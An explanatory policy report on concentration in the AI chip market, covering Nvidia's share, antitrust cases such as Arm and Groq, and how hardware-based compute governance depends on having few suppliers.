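# Competition policy for AI chips and the governance of computing power through a few suppliers

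## AI chips, their makers and two policies that pull apart

AI chips are processors that do the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence, in data centres that hold thousands of them. Some are graphics processors (GPUs), first designed to draw images for video games, and others are more specialised. People in the field call the chips' processing power "compute". Developers need compute both to train an AI system and to run it afterwards.

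An American company, Nvidia, designs the chips that provide most of the world's AI compute, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all AI chips, including those of Nvidia's rivals. Many governments would like more choice, so their competition authorities investigate Nvidia and their industry ministries fund companies trying to compete with it. But governments also want to know who is building powerful AI, and to keep some buyers from getting the chips needed to build it. Much of the planning for this assumes that a few suppliers will keep making nearly all the chips.

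### From design to data centre

Nvidia is a "fabless" company, meaning it designs and sells chips but pays someone else to make them. AMD, its closest rival in GPUs, does the same. Such companies have tens of thousands of employees and take a year or longer to design a cutting-edge AI chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Their engineers use specialised software and license ready-made blocks of circuitry rather than design every part from scratch. According to the OECD paper *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, Cadence, Synopsys and Arm together have more than 60% of the market for design software and 70% of the market for licensed blocks.

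The big cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, design chips as well. Google has its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon has Trainium. Both have outside help. Broadcom is Google's long-standing partner on the TPU, and Marvell and Alchip have supported Amazon's chip team, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development.)

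The designer sends files describing the chip's physical layout to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry for AI chips is almost always TSMC. The OECD paper puts TSMC's share of contract chipmaking above 60% overall and at 90% for the most advanced chips. TSMC's management said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI chips used its technology. Samsung and Intel also run advanced factories, and Samsung has sought orders for custom chips like Google's, but few firms have the skill to compete for this work.

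The foundry starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon about 30 centimetres across. Lithography machines print the circuit patterns onto it. The latest generations of chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Nikon and Canon also sell lithography machines, but theirs are not precise enough for AI chips.

A processor this fast needs memory that can keep up with it. High-bandwidth memory is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and it comes mostly from three companies: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. In late 2025, its supply was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The memory makers ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the processor in a single package. Separate firms such as ASE and Amkor used to do the packaging,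 but TSMC, Samsung and Intel now do more of it themselves for advanced chips.

The packaged chip, which draws about 1,000 watts at full load, then goes into a server in a data centre. Ownership of these chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, with Google holding the most. AI developers typically get their compute from cloud providers like these.

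Huawei, the Chinese technology company, relies on a largely separate manufacturing chain for its Ascend chips because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC. Ascend chips made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

Several stages are chokepoints, meaning that nearly all AI chips pass through them and few firms control them. ASML is the only firm at its stage, and TSMC is nearly alone at its own. Nvidia leads the design stage, which is one of the less concentrated stages.

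### How large Nvidia's share is

Published estimates of Nvidia's share range from about half to about 90%, mostly because they measure different things. The highest, about 90% of the market for AI accelerators, comes from 财联社's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an August article from a Chinese financial news service. The OECD paper cites estimates of over 80%, but only for GPUs used in AI, which excludes Google's and Amazon's designs. In November 2026 Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put Nvidia at about three-fifths of AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia chips provided over 66% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 but made up only about half of the chips, because the average Nvidia chip is more powerful than the average rival chip.

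The lower figures include chips that never went on sale. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind many of these numbers, covers five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It includes Google's TPUs even when Google installs them in its own buildings. To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts each into "H100-equivalents" by dividing the number of 8-bit operations the chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's seventh-generation TPU equals about 2.3 H100s, so a million of them count as 2.3 million. The conversion uses chips' specifications, and chips in use can fall short of these. Most of the shipment estimates are also uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

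The quarterly estimates published with Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* make it possible to work out Nvidia's share both ways. For the third quarter of 2024 they come to:

| Designer | Compute shipped (thousand H100-equivalents) | Where the chips went |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 832 | Mainly outside customers |
| Google | 183 | Google's own data centres |
| AMD | 169 | Mainly outside customers |
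| Amazon | 132 | Amazon's own data centres |
| Huawei | 45 | Mainly the Chinese market |

Nvidia has 61% of the total, or 80% if Google and Amazon are excluded because nobody else could buy their chips at the time. The Amazon figure is probably too high. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the institute cut its estimate of Trainium2 shipments from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million in March 2026. Correcting for that would add a percentage point or two to Nvidia's 61% and leave most of the gap between the two shares.

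Which of the two shares to use depends on the question. Until recently, a company that wanted to own its chips could not buy a TPU, but it could rent one through Google's cloud. A competition authority has to decide whether renting is a close enough substitute for buying to belong in the same market.

That decision is getting harder, because Google and Amazon have begun selling their chips to other companies. Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter, according to a November item on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. That is about eleven times the Google figure in the table. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has also started shipping its first chip for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Broadcom's chief executive says that Google's newest TPU at least matches Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPU, but Broadcom sells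 the TPU and has an interest in promoting it.

More challengers are preparing to enter the market. 财联社 cites a count by Jon Peddie Research of about 150 companies working on more than 200 AI chip designs. It also puts Nvidia's profit margin at 75%, about 20 points above its nearest competitor's, and a margin that high attracts rivals. Scarce factory capacity holds them back, and so does software. Nvidia's CUDA, the programming environment for its chips, has become the industry standard, so a customer who changes supplier may also have to change tools.

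China is becoming a separate market for AI chips. The OECD paper cites estimates that Nvidia still had 54% of that market in 2025 and Huawei had 28%. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese makers had passed 50% by July 2026. But Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72% in the United States.

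### What competition law and industrial policy do

Competition law, or antitrust law in American usage, exists to keep companies competing with one another. Three parts of it apply to companies.

Under merger control, companies planning a large takeover must notify the competition authority before they complete it. The authority can go to court or use its own powers to stop the deal, or it can approve the deal with conditions. If Nvidia wanted to buy a promising challenger, the authority would assess whether the deal would leave customers with noticeably less choice.

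The rules on abuse of dominance (in the United States, monopolisation) concern how a powerful company behaves. Being large is legal, and so is winning customers with a better product. A dominant chipmaker can break these rules if it uses its position to shut rivals out, for example by sending scarce chips first to customers who promise not to buy elsewhere. Authorities have looked into Nvidia's conduct under such rules.

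A third body of rules covers agreements between companies. Rivals may not fix prices or divide up customers, and an agreement among them to refuse certain buyers can also be illegal. So without a government order, chipmakers would have to consider antitrust law before agreeing to withhold chips from a risky customer.

State aid rules, which are part of European Union law, bind governments instead. A member state may not give selected companies an advantage that distorts competition and affects trade within the EU unless an exemption applies or the European Commission approves it. For instance, a German grant for a chip factory may need the Commission's approval. The United States has no general equivalent.

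Competition law can keep the market open to new chipmakers, but it cannot create them. Governments use industrial policy to try to do that, or more broadly to build up industries they think the market will not build by itself. They usually use grants, tax credits, cheap loans and government orders. Their aim may be more competition, but often it is not. A government that fears losing access to Taiwanese factories wants production at home, and may be content with a single national champion. Even then, the world gains a supplier if the champion succeeds.

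### Compute governance and features in the hardware

Compute governance means steering how people develop and use AI by monitoring, allocating or restricting compute. AI development also needs data and algorithms, but anyone can copy and share those, whereas chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the standard account, lists four properties that make chips useful for governing AI: large collections of them are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, officials can measure and check quantities of computing power, and a few companies dominate several steps of production. Only the last property depends directly on the number of suppliers.

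The paper then describes three ways governments could use compute to govern AI. They could monitor AI development, for instance by keeping an international register of AI chips or having cloud companies report very large training runs. They could direct compute towards uses they favour, such as beneficial research. They could also enforce rules by cutting off a developer's access to compute for breaking them, or by limiting how many chips can work together. The paper also warns that badly designed controls could invade privacy and concentrate power, and its many co-authors disagree about which of the measures are desirable.

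Several governments already impose legal obligations on developers of AI models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The United States has also restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has tightened and loosened the rules several times. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had still brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country.

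A paper export licence does little to show where a chip goes after it leaves the warehouse. This has led to interest in governance features, which are functions in a chip, its firmware or its casing that let someone verify or limit where or how the chip is used. Many writers call them hardware-enabled mechanisms.

Location verification checks whether a chip is at the location reported by its owner or listed in its export licence. In one version, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but to make it seem nearer, a smuggler would have to steal the key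 or find some way to answer without the chip.

In remote attestation, a chip sends cryptographic proof of its hardware and the software it is running. The chip computes a short fingerprint of its firmware as it starts up and signs the fingerprint on request. Whoever requested it compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. A cloud customer could use this before entrusting a chip with confidential data, and an inspector could use it to find out whether somebody has replaced the firmware that runs the location check.

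An operating licence that must be renewed goes further, because it can stop the chip from working. The chip carries a digitally signed permit for a fixed period or a fixed amount of computation. When the permit runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new one. If a chip turned up in the wrong country, the issuer could refuse to renew its permit. Buyers would probably object to this more than to a location check, because the issuer could also disable a great deal of other people's equipment.

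### The conflict

A competition authority worried about Nvidia looks first at the chips that customers can buy, where Nvidia has 80% or 90% of the market. An official who wants location verification on AI chips needs to know coverage, the share of new AI compute that carries a given governance feature. New AI compute includes Google's TPUs whether Google sells them or keeps them. If only Nvidia built in the feature, and new chips were divided among designers roughly as existing ones are, coverage would be between three-fifths and two-thirds. To cover the rest, the official would have to deal with Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and Huawei answers to the Chinese government.

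Governments that use competition law and industrial policy to open the AI chip market are trying to raise the number of independent suppliers, companies that decide for themselves what goes into a chip and who may have it. Each challenger that succeeds adds to that number. Compute governance is easier when there are few such companies and all of them answer to governments that cooperate with each other.

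## How having few suppliers makes AI chips easier to govern, and what it costs

Governments can control compute more easily than the other inputs to AI, and the small number of chipmakers is only part of the reason. Sastry and colleagues rate compute, data, algorithms and skilled people on how easily officials could detect each one, keep it from someone and measure it, and on how few sources it has. Only compute rates high on all four criteria.

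A large training run is easy to detect because it needs thousands of chips in a building that uses a great deal of electricity. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that the world had only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023. Computing power is also fairly simple to withhold, because two customers cannot use the same processing power at the same time. An inspector can measure it by counting the chips, looking up their speed and estimating how large a model they could train in a month.

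Concentrated supply would do little to make chips easier to govern without these other properties. Trained AI models also rate high for concentration in the comparison, since few organisations make the best ones, but they rate low for detection and measurement. A trained model is a file, and once copies are circulating, having few original developers hardly helps to control their use.

### What a short list of suppliers adds

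According to Sastry and colleagues, concentration makes compute even easier to detect, withhold and measure. It helps partly because officials have fewer companies to persuade. If one company makes most new chips, an official who wants a governance feature in most of them needs to persuade only that company. If five companies of similar size make them, each has a reason to wait for the others, because the first to add a feature that buyers dislike could lose sales.

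In *On Labs and Fabs*, Aguirre (2024) maps the links between 25 companies in the AI supply chain. Aguirre similarly argues that firms controlling several stages could set industry standards more easily, including standards for monitors and shutdown mechanisms in the hardware, but adds that the same conditions make collusion more likely, as with the makers of DRAM memory chips.

Having fewer suppliers also usually means fewer designs to inspect. Before relying on remote attestation, inspectors have to know where a chip stores its secret key, how its firmware starts up and how an owner might interfere with either. They have to repeat much of this work for each company's chips and, even if there is only one supplier, some of it for each new generation.

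Having few suppliers also makes it easier to keep track of AI chips. Sastry and colleagues describe an international registry where chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an AI chip. Each chip would have an identifier, perhaps based on tiny manufacturing differences unique to that chip. Auditors could compare the registry with the chips in a data centre and hold the last registered owner responsible for any that were missing. Sastry and colleagues are less worried about unregistered "ghost chips", because factories for advanced chips are so hard to build.

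If one chipmaker dominated the market, its sales records would identify the first buyers of most chips in such a registry. Later owners would be just as hard to trace, since a chip may pass through several resellers no matter how few companies design chips. Sales records would also miss chips that cloud companies make for their own use, which provide most of Google's compute, according to Epoch AI.

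Having few suppliers also means that fewer companies can undermine a governance scheme by staying out of it. If a chipmaker with 1% of the market declines to build in location verification, a large buyer trying to avoid the check will struggle to get enough chips from it. A refusal by the market leader would be much more serious because that company could supply such buyers.

### Coverage with and without a binding rule

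Coverage is the combined market share of the suppliers whose chips carry the feature:

coverage = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + s₃f₃ + …

Here, s is a supplier's share of new AI compute, and f is 1 if its chips carry the feature and 0 otherwise. The table applies the formula to two imaginary markets.

| | Three suppliers (80%, 10%, 10%) | Five suppliers (40%, 20%, 20%, 10%, 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the largest supplier volunteers | 80% | 40% |
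| All volunteer except the largest | 20% | 60% |
| Suppliers needed for 90% coverage | 2 | 4 |
| A binding law reaches every supplier | 100% | 100% |
| A binding law misses one supplier with 10% | 90% | 90% |

If officials rely on voluntary cooperation, a market with one leading supplier is easier to govern, as long as that supplier cooperates. A binding law removes most of this advantage. If the law misses a supplier with a tenth of the market, it still covers 90% of the chips, whether those come from two companies or four. More suppliers would still mean more inspections and more chances to overlook a violation, but a government can hire more inspectors.

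So once rules are binding, the suppliers' jurisdiction matters more than their number. Concentration can even make governance harder, because if the supplier of 80% of new compute were in a country that refused to cooperate, a law that bound every other supplier would cover only the remaining 20%.

The real market already looks like this in some respects. A chart on the data-graphics site Voronoi puts Nvidia at about 65.5% of the compute that the five main designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Its figures for the others work out to roughly 22% for Google, 5% each for AMD and Amazon, and 3% for Huawei. Nvidia and Google could together have covered 87% of that compute, and a third company would have been needed to pass 90%. A US law that bound all four American designers would have covered 97%. Google's chip shipments have grown a lot since then, so Nvidia's cooperation alone probably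 counts for less now. The law would still cover about the same share as long as Huawei's share stayed small.

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates the index for many stages of the AI supply chain and notes that US agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The imaginary market with three suppliers scores 6,600 and the one with five scores 2,600, while the shipments in the Voronoi chart come to about 4,800. A competition authority would therefore have reason to want more rivals even in the five-supplier market, where the largest supplier could already give officials only half the coverage it could in the three-supplier market.

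Even when most new chips carry a governance feature, most chips in use may lack it at first. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues for several layers of AI safeguards, says engineers might add some governance features to existing hardware, but older chips would run for years with few or no guarantees. How long this matters depends on how fast total AI compute grows. Suppose it keeps doubling every seven months, as Epoch AI estimates it has been, and nobody retires any old chips. If 80% of new compute carried a feature from now on, 40% of all AI compute would have it after seven months and 70% after 21 months. The old chips would by then be an eighth of the total, but anyone who had collected enough of them could still train a model on them.

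The formula also treats market shares as fixed, but a voluntary feature could change them. Some customers would switch to a supplier without the feature, and they would have more alternatives in a market with more suppliers. Suppliers that adopted the feature would then lose sales, and a smaller share of chips would have it. A binding law prevents this among the suppliers it covers, though customers could still buy from a supplier outside its reach.

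### The price of compute

A dominant supplier can also influence who gets compute by charging more for it. Nvidia's high profit margin suggests that its chips would be cheaper if it had stronger rivals, and cheaper chips would let more developers afford large training runs. Prices might fall slowly, because a new chip designer has to compete for the same scarce memory and factory capacity. It is hard to say whether cheaper compute would make AI more dangerous.

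Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied it with a mathematical model of developers racing to build a powerful AI system. All of them choose at the same time how much compute to buy, and each divides its compute between making its system more capable and making it safer. The results follow these two equations:

performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

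safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B set how productive a developer is at each task. The exponents α and β set how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. The exponent θ sets how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets more capable.

A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of everyone's total performance. The winner collects a prize only if there is no disaster, and a disaster leaves every developer worse off. "Safety" in the second equation means the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, so a value of 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90% chance of not causing one. In the main version of the model any developer can cause a disaster, while in a second version only the winner can.

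If all developers are alike, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely when θ is greater than α/β, and more likely when θ is smaller. Suppose compute becomes so expensive that a developer halves its spending on both performance and safety. It does less safety work, but its system is also less capable and so easier to make safe. Together, these effects multiply safety by (1/2)^(α − θβ), which is greater than 1 only if θ is greater than α/β.

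Take α and β both at 0.5, so that safety and performance each grow with the square root of compute, and a developer that starts with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. Halving its compute raises that chance to about 91.5% if θ is 1.5. If θ is 0.5, the chance drops to about 88%. (The example keeps the split between safety and performance fixed, whereas developers in the model can change it.)

Nobody knows the real value of θ. Jensen and colleagues suspect that the trade-off between safety and performance is significant, which would favour more expensive compute. But they point out that θ could be low, or even negative, in markets such as self-driving cars, where customers refuse to buy anything unsafe.

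The model's results change when developers pay different prices. If one developer gets compute cheaply enough, the risk of disaster falls towards zero, because its rivals can no longer keep up and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. A smaller discount can make the race more dangerous. In the version where only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising a developer helps if it thinks safety is much harder than its rival does, but often makes things worse if it is only somewhat more cautious.

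A dominant chipmaker can favour one developer with a discount more easily than a chipmaker with strong rivals can, because the developers that miss out have fewer alternative suppliers. But the party that sets prices in the model wants to make AI safer, while a real chipmaker mostly wants to make money, so there is no reason to expect Nvidia to charge the prices that Jensen and colleagues would recommend.

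The model also leaves out inputs other than compute, prizes that grow with the winner's performance, and developers entering or leaving the race. Leaving out entry is a serious gap, because the usual fear about cheap compute is that more developers could afford it and some would be reckless. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer at selected values rather than proving them, and describe them as robust observations about how the model behaves.

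Even if more expensive compute turned out to be safer, that would be a weak argument for protecting Nvidia, because a government could tax AI chips instead and the public would get the money. But a tax in one country could push data centres into another, whereas a dominant supplier can charge high prices everywhere.

### The costs of depending on one supplier

A company that provides most of the coverage can bargain hard. In the three-supplier market, officials who fail to win over the leading supplier can get no more than 20% coverage without a law. They cannot credibly threaten to buy from someone else, and punishing the company by restricting its sales at home would hurt their own AI industry.

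Nvidia has had some success lobbying in Washington. The Trump administration at first called sales to China of the H20, an Nvidia AI chip, a "loophole". According to CPO Magazine, it then granted a waiver in July 2025 after intense personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. In August 2026 the company set up a political action committee, a fund for donations to candidates (Lee, 2026, *Nvidia forms PAC to expand Washington lobbying*).

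Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped direct a campaign of nearly $10.5 million to keep the Chinese market open to the chip industry, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. The campaign was run at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he has long been a board member. Sources told CBS that Teter spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs export controls. After Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, the senior Democrats on two congressional committees opened an investigation into the administration's recent dealings with the company, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November 2026, as NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*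 (2026).

Some of this lobbying would happen in any market. The association represents the whole industry, and if there were several medium-sized chipmakers, they might all want to sell to China. But a company with most of the sales gets most of the benefit from a looser rule, so it has good reason to pay for lobbying even if nobody else contributes. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a firm the means and the motive to gain political power, which it can then use to protect its market power.

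The supplier also knows far more about its chips than officials do. In August 2025, the US government was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification and an assessment of ways to stop unauthorised use. That month Nvidia published a post opposing "backdoors", hidden ways into a system, and "kill switches", which can disable a chip remotely (PC Perspective, *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware*, 2025). Supporters of the bill replied in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids such mechanisms.

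The two sides were partly arguing about different features, since a chip can report its location without giving anyone the power to shut it down. But even a location check needs extra software and secret keys, and officials without engineers of their own would struggle to judge how risky those are. More competition would make governance easier in this respect, because if a second strong supplier sold chips with a working location check, officials could test it and see whether Nvidia's objections held up.

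Officials who depend on a company for information may start to adopt its views. In the worst case this becomes regulatory capture, where a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to supervise. Sastry and colleagues warn that if governments gain more control over compute, powerful companies may try to use that control for their own ends. A government that relied on Nvidia for all its chip controls would also have a reason to shield the company from competitors, and an antitrust authority that wanted to act against Nvidia might meet resistance from other officials.

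Controls of this kind also pose security problems. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argues that they create single points of failure, where one flaw can bring down a whole system. His main example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and the government's access made people trust it less.

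The Clipper Chip is more like a revocable operating licence than a location check. Breaking a location check could let smugglers fake a chip's location, while breaking the licence system might let attackers stop other people's chips from working. In both cases, the damage grows with the share of chips covered. A flaw in the largest supplier's version would affect up to 80% of new compute in the three-supplier market and up to 40% in the other.

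Adding suppliers would reduce this risk only if their designs differed. The processor flaw Spectre affected chips from Intel and AMD as well as Arm's designs, because they all used a similar technique to run faster. Chipmakers that licensed the same security block could also share a flaw.

A feature also gives power to whoever controls it. Location reports would show them where customers keep their compute, and renewable licences would let them turn it off. Akimitsu borrows two terms for this from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. A state with authority over the central points of a network can watch what flows through them (the panopticon effect) and can cut off its adversaries (the chokepoint effect).

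In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had backdoors, PC Gamer reported. Nvidia denied that they did. Such suspicion gives other countries a reason to develop their own chips. Sastry and colleagues warn that cutting countries off from compute could lead to a wholly separate supply chain. Fear of being cut off could have the same effect, and the controls would then have helped to end the concentration of suppliers they relied on.

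Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that control over computing was still fairly widely distributed, and that the existing providers did not seem to use it for political ends. It is harder to call control over AI compute widely distributed now that five companies own 71% of it, by Epoch AI's estimate. A governance feature controlled by one organisation would concentrate power further.

### Why some people would still accept the costs

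One answer from people who would rather keep the number of suppliers small is to divide control over the rules built into AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a second processor to each chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor would check claims about how the owner was using the chip without exposing the owner's data, and it could also enforce rules. The right to change the rules could belong to the owner alone, or changes could require the agreement of a minimum number of governments. Neither Nvidia, even if it built most of the world's AI chips, nor the US government alone could then decide the rules. The scheme would still require trust in the manufacturer, which makes the enclosure and the processor, and early versions may have to compromise on security, according to the proposal.

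*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of independent security blocks in each chip to address the single point of failure. Defeating one block would not unlock the whole chip, and several parties might have to approve a chip's use together. This would make a chip harder to tamper with in a laboratory, but it would help less against a flaw in the block's design, because every copy would have the same flaw.

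Laws could also limit the power. Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer devices and small-scale computing. This would leave nearly all chips unaffected, since they estimate that AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022. They also want officials to review the controls at least once a year, and suggest public consultation on new rules, internal inspectors and protection for whistleblowers. These safeguards would help against careless or overreaching officials but would do little about a supplier's bargaining power, which comes from its market share.

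Another answer is that more chip designers would leave much of the dependence in place. Akimitsu scores advanced chip packaging, which TSMC dominates, at 8,100 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of market concentration, and the most advanced lithography, where ASML has a monopoly, at 10,000. Akimitsu argues that antitrust law can do little about such chokepoints in other countries. But TSMC and ASML do not write AI chip firmware, so a second strong designer would still give officials another company to ask about a governance feature.

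The strongest reason to accept the drawbacks of having few suppliers is the belief that AI will otherwise do far more harm. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that AI development on its present course is likely to end in catastrophe, possibly human extinction. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on this risk. They want governments to build the means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, and they list controls on specialised chips among the methods researchers should study. Someone who agrees with them may think lobbying and even some regulatory capture are worth tolerating to reduce that risk.

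Barnett and Scher worry about the power this would create. They rate the danger of getting stuck with harmful conditions, such as a lasting global dictatorship, as medium under an international halt, the same as under the present approach of light regulation. They rate it as high if the US government races to build advanced AI and tries to control it worldwide.

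## How antitrust enforcement tries to open the AI chip market

To act against Nvidia, a competition authority needs a theory of harm, meaning an explanation of how the company's conduct keeps rivals out and leaves customers worse off. The complaints concern Nvidia's CUDA software, its sales of chips together with networking equipment, its allocation of scarce chips, and its deals with smaller companies.

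### Software, bundles and queues

CUDA, Nvidia's set of programming tools, locks in AI developers. Code written with it runs fast on Nvidia's chips but has to be converted before it runs on another company's. Moving to AMD means rewriting parts of the code and testing everything again, so AMD's chips have to be cheaper by more than the cost of switching. And because AMD has fewer customers, fewer programmers write tools for its chips, which makes the next customer less likely to switch.

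Jensen Huang said in 2024 that Nvidia's chips cost so little to own and run that "even when the competitor's chips are free, it's not cheap enough". Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal quote this as a boast in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026). But a company with a much better product could truthfully make the same claim, and writing good software for your own hardware is generally legal. An authority would probably need to find other conduct, such as contract terms that stop customers from leaving. Nvidia's CUDA licence, for example, has forbidden users to decompile CUDA's output to run it on other companies' chips.

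The bundling complaint is about the cables and switches that connect thousands of chips in a data centre. Nvidia has sold these since it bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020. According to Data Center Dynamics, rivals told the US Justice Department that customers who bought both chips and cables from Nvidia paid less for each.

A small discount for buying two products together can shut out an efficient rival. Suppose a customer needs $100 million of chips and $20 million of networking equipment, and Nvidia takes 10% off the whole order if the customer buys both, bringing the total to $108 million. The chips alone still cost $100 million, so a rival seller of networking equipment can charge at most $8 million to match the offer. That is 60% below Nvidia's list price, and the rival may be unable to afford it even if its equipment is just as good and costs no more to make.

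Other complaints describe pressure rather than discounts. Some companies said Nvidia limited how many chips customers could buy unless they also bought its other products. Microsoft reportedly feared that its Nvidia chips would arrive later if it did not buy Nvidia's cables. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. DoJ launches Nvidia antitrust investigation* reports an allegation that Nvidia charged customers more for networking equipment if they chose AI chips from AMD or Intel. Nvidia denied such practices and said it allocated its GPUs fairly.

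Threats about supply work best during a shortage. A customer that buys some chips from AMD would normally risk losing a discount at most, but when Nvidia cannot meet demand, the same customer might fall months behind its competitors. Even without a threat, cloud companies will hesitate to place large orders elsewhere if they believe Nvidia punishes customers who do.

Ten advocacy groups complained about Nvidia in a 2024 letter to the Justice Department, calling the company "the world's chip gatekeeper" (Fortune, 2024). Warren and Blumenthal mention an allegation that Nvidia gives priority to companies in which it owns a stake. Nvidia also helps smaller cloud companies finance their purchases of its chips, and *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (LeMagIT, 2026) reports that this financing could expose it to an antitrust case.

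A shortage also makes favouritism harder to prove. Nvidia cannot fill every order on time, and it may have a good reason to serve one customer first, such as that customer's data centre being ready while another's has no power yet. Investigators would need internal messages, or delivery records that show customers losing their place in the queue after they bought from a rival.

### The attempt to buy Arm

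The Arm case shows how regulators can stop a takeover before it harms competition. In 2020 Nvidia agreed to pay $40 billion for Arm, the British company that licenses processor designs to much of the chip industry. Regulators worried about Arm's designs for CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside AI chips in a data centre.

*Compute and Antitrust* (Belfield, 2023) describes the European Commission's fears that Nvidia's proposed purchase of Arm would harm competition. Several of Nvidia's competitors built their processors from Arm's designs, and Nvidia could have used its ownership of Arm to refuse them licences or give them worse access. Licensees also had to share commercially sensitive information with Arm, and might have stopped sharing it if it reached a competitor. Nvidia could also have directed Arm's research towards the products that earned Nvidia the most, so that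 the designs other licensees relied on improved more slowly.

Nvidia offered to keep Arm as a neutral supplier, but the Commission rejected the commitments as inadequate and opened an in-depth investigation in October 2021. Belfield notes that authorities generally dislike promises about future behaviour because somebody has to monitor compliance for years. A monitor could have checked whether Arm still granted licences, but would have struggled to say which research projects Arm would have chosen if it had stayed independent.

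The US Federal Trade Commission and the British competition authority also opposed the deal, and Nvidia dropped it in early 2022 after making little progress with regulators. Any one of the three authorities could probably have stopped it, because Arm sells worldwide and could hardly separate its European or American business to satisfy one of them. Mergers also have deadlines after which either party may walk away, so a long investigation can be enough to end a deal.

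The outcome left the number of AI chip designers unchanged but kept an important supplier to several of them independent. If Nvidia owned Arm, officials seeking a security function in both the leading AI chips and the processor designs that many other companies use could ask one company instead of two. But Nvidia's competitors would probably be more willing to accept the function from an Arm that Nvidia does not control.

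### The Groq deal

Nvidia took a different route with Groq, an American start-up that designs chips for inference, or running trained AI models. The companies announced on 24 December 2025 that Nvidia would license Groq's technology and hire many of its important employees, including its founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra. The senators' letter puts the price at $20 billion, while Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives $17 billion. The lower figure may exclude hiring costs, but nobody has established this.

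This is a licence-and-hire deal, in which a large firm licenses a rival's technology and hires its leaders without buying the company. The licence is non-exclusive, so Groq still owns its designs and may license them to others. US merger rules can treat an exclusive licence as the purchase of an asset, but they normally don't treat a non-exclusive licence that way, and they don't count hiring people as a purchase either.

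In their letter of 19 March 2026, Warren and Blumenthal argue that Nvidia had "effectively acquired Groq in all but name". They say other companies would get little from a licence because the people who would have improved the technology now work for Nvidia. They also point to OpenAI, which had reportedly considered Groq's chips for some inference work. The talks ended after the Nvidia deal, and OpenAI later agreed to buy three gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia. Three days before the letter, Nvidia had announced an inference processor containing Groq's technology.

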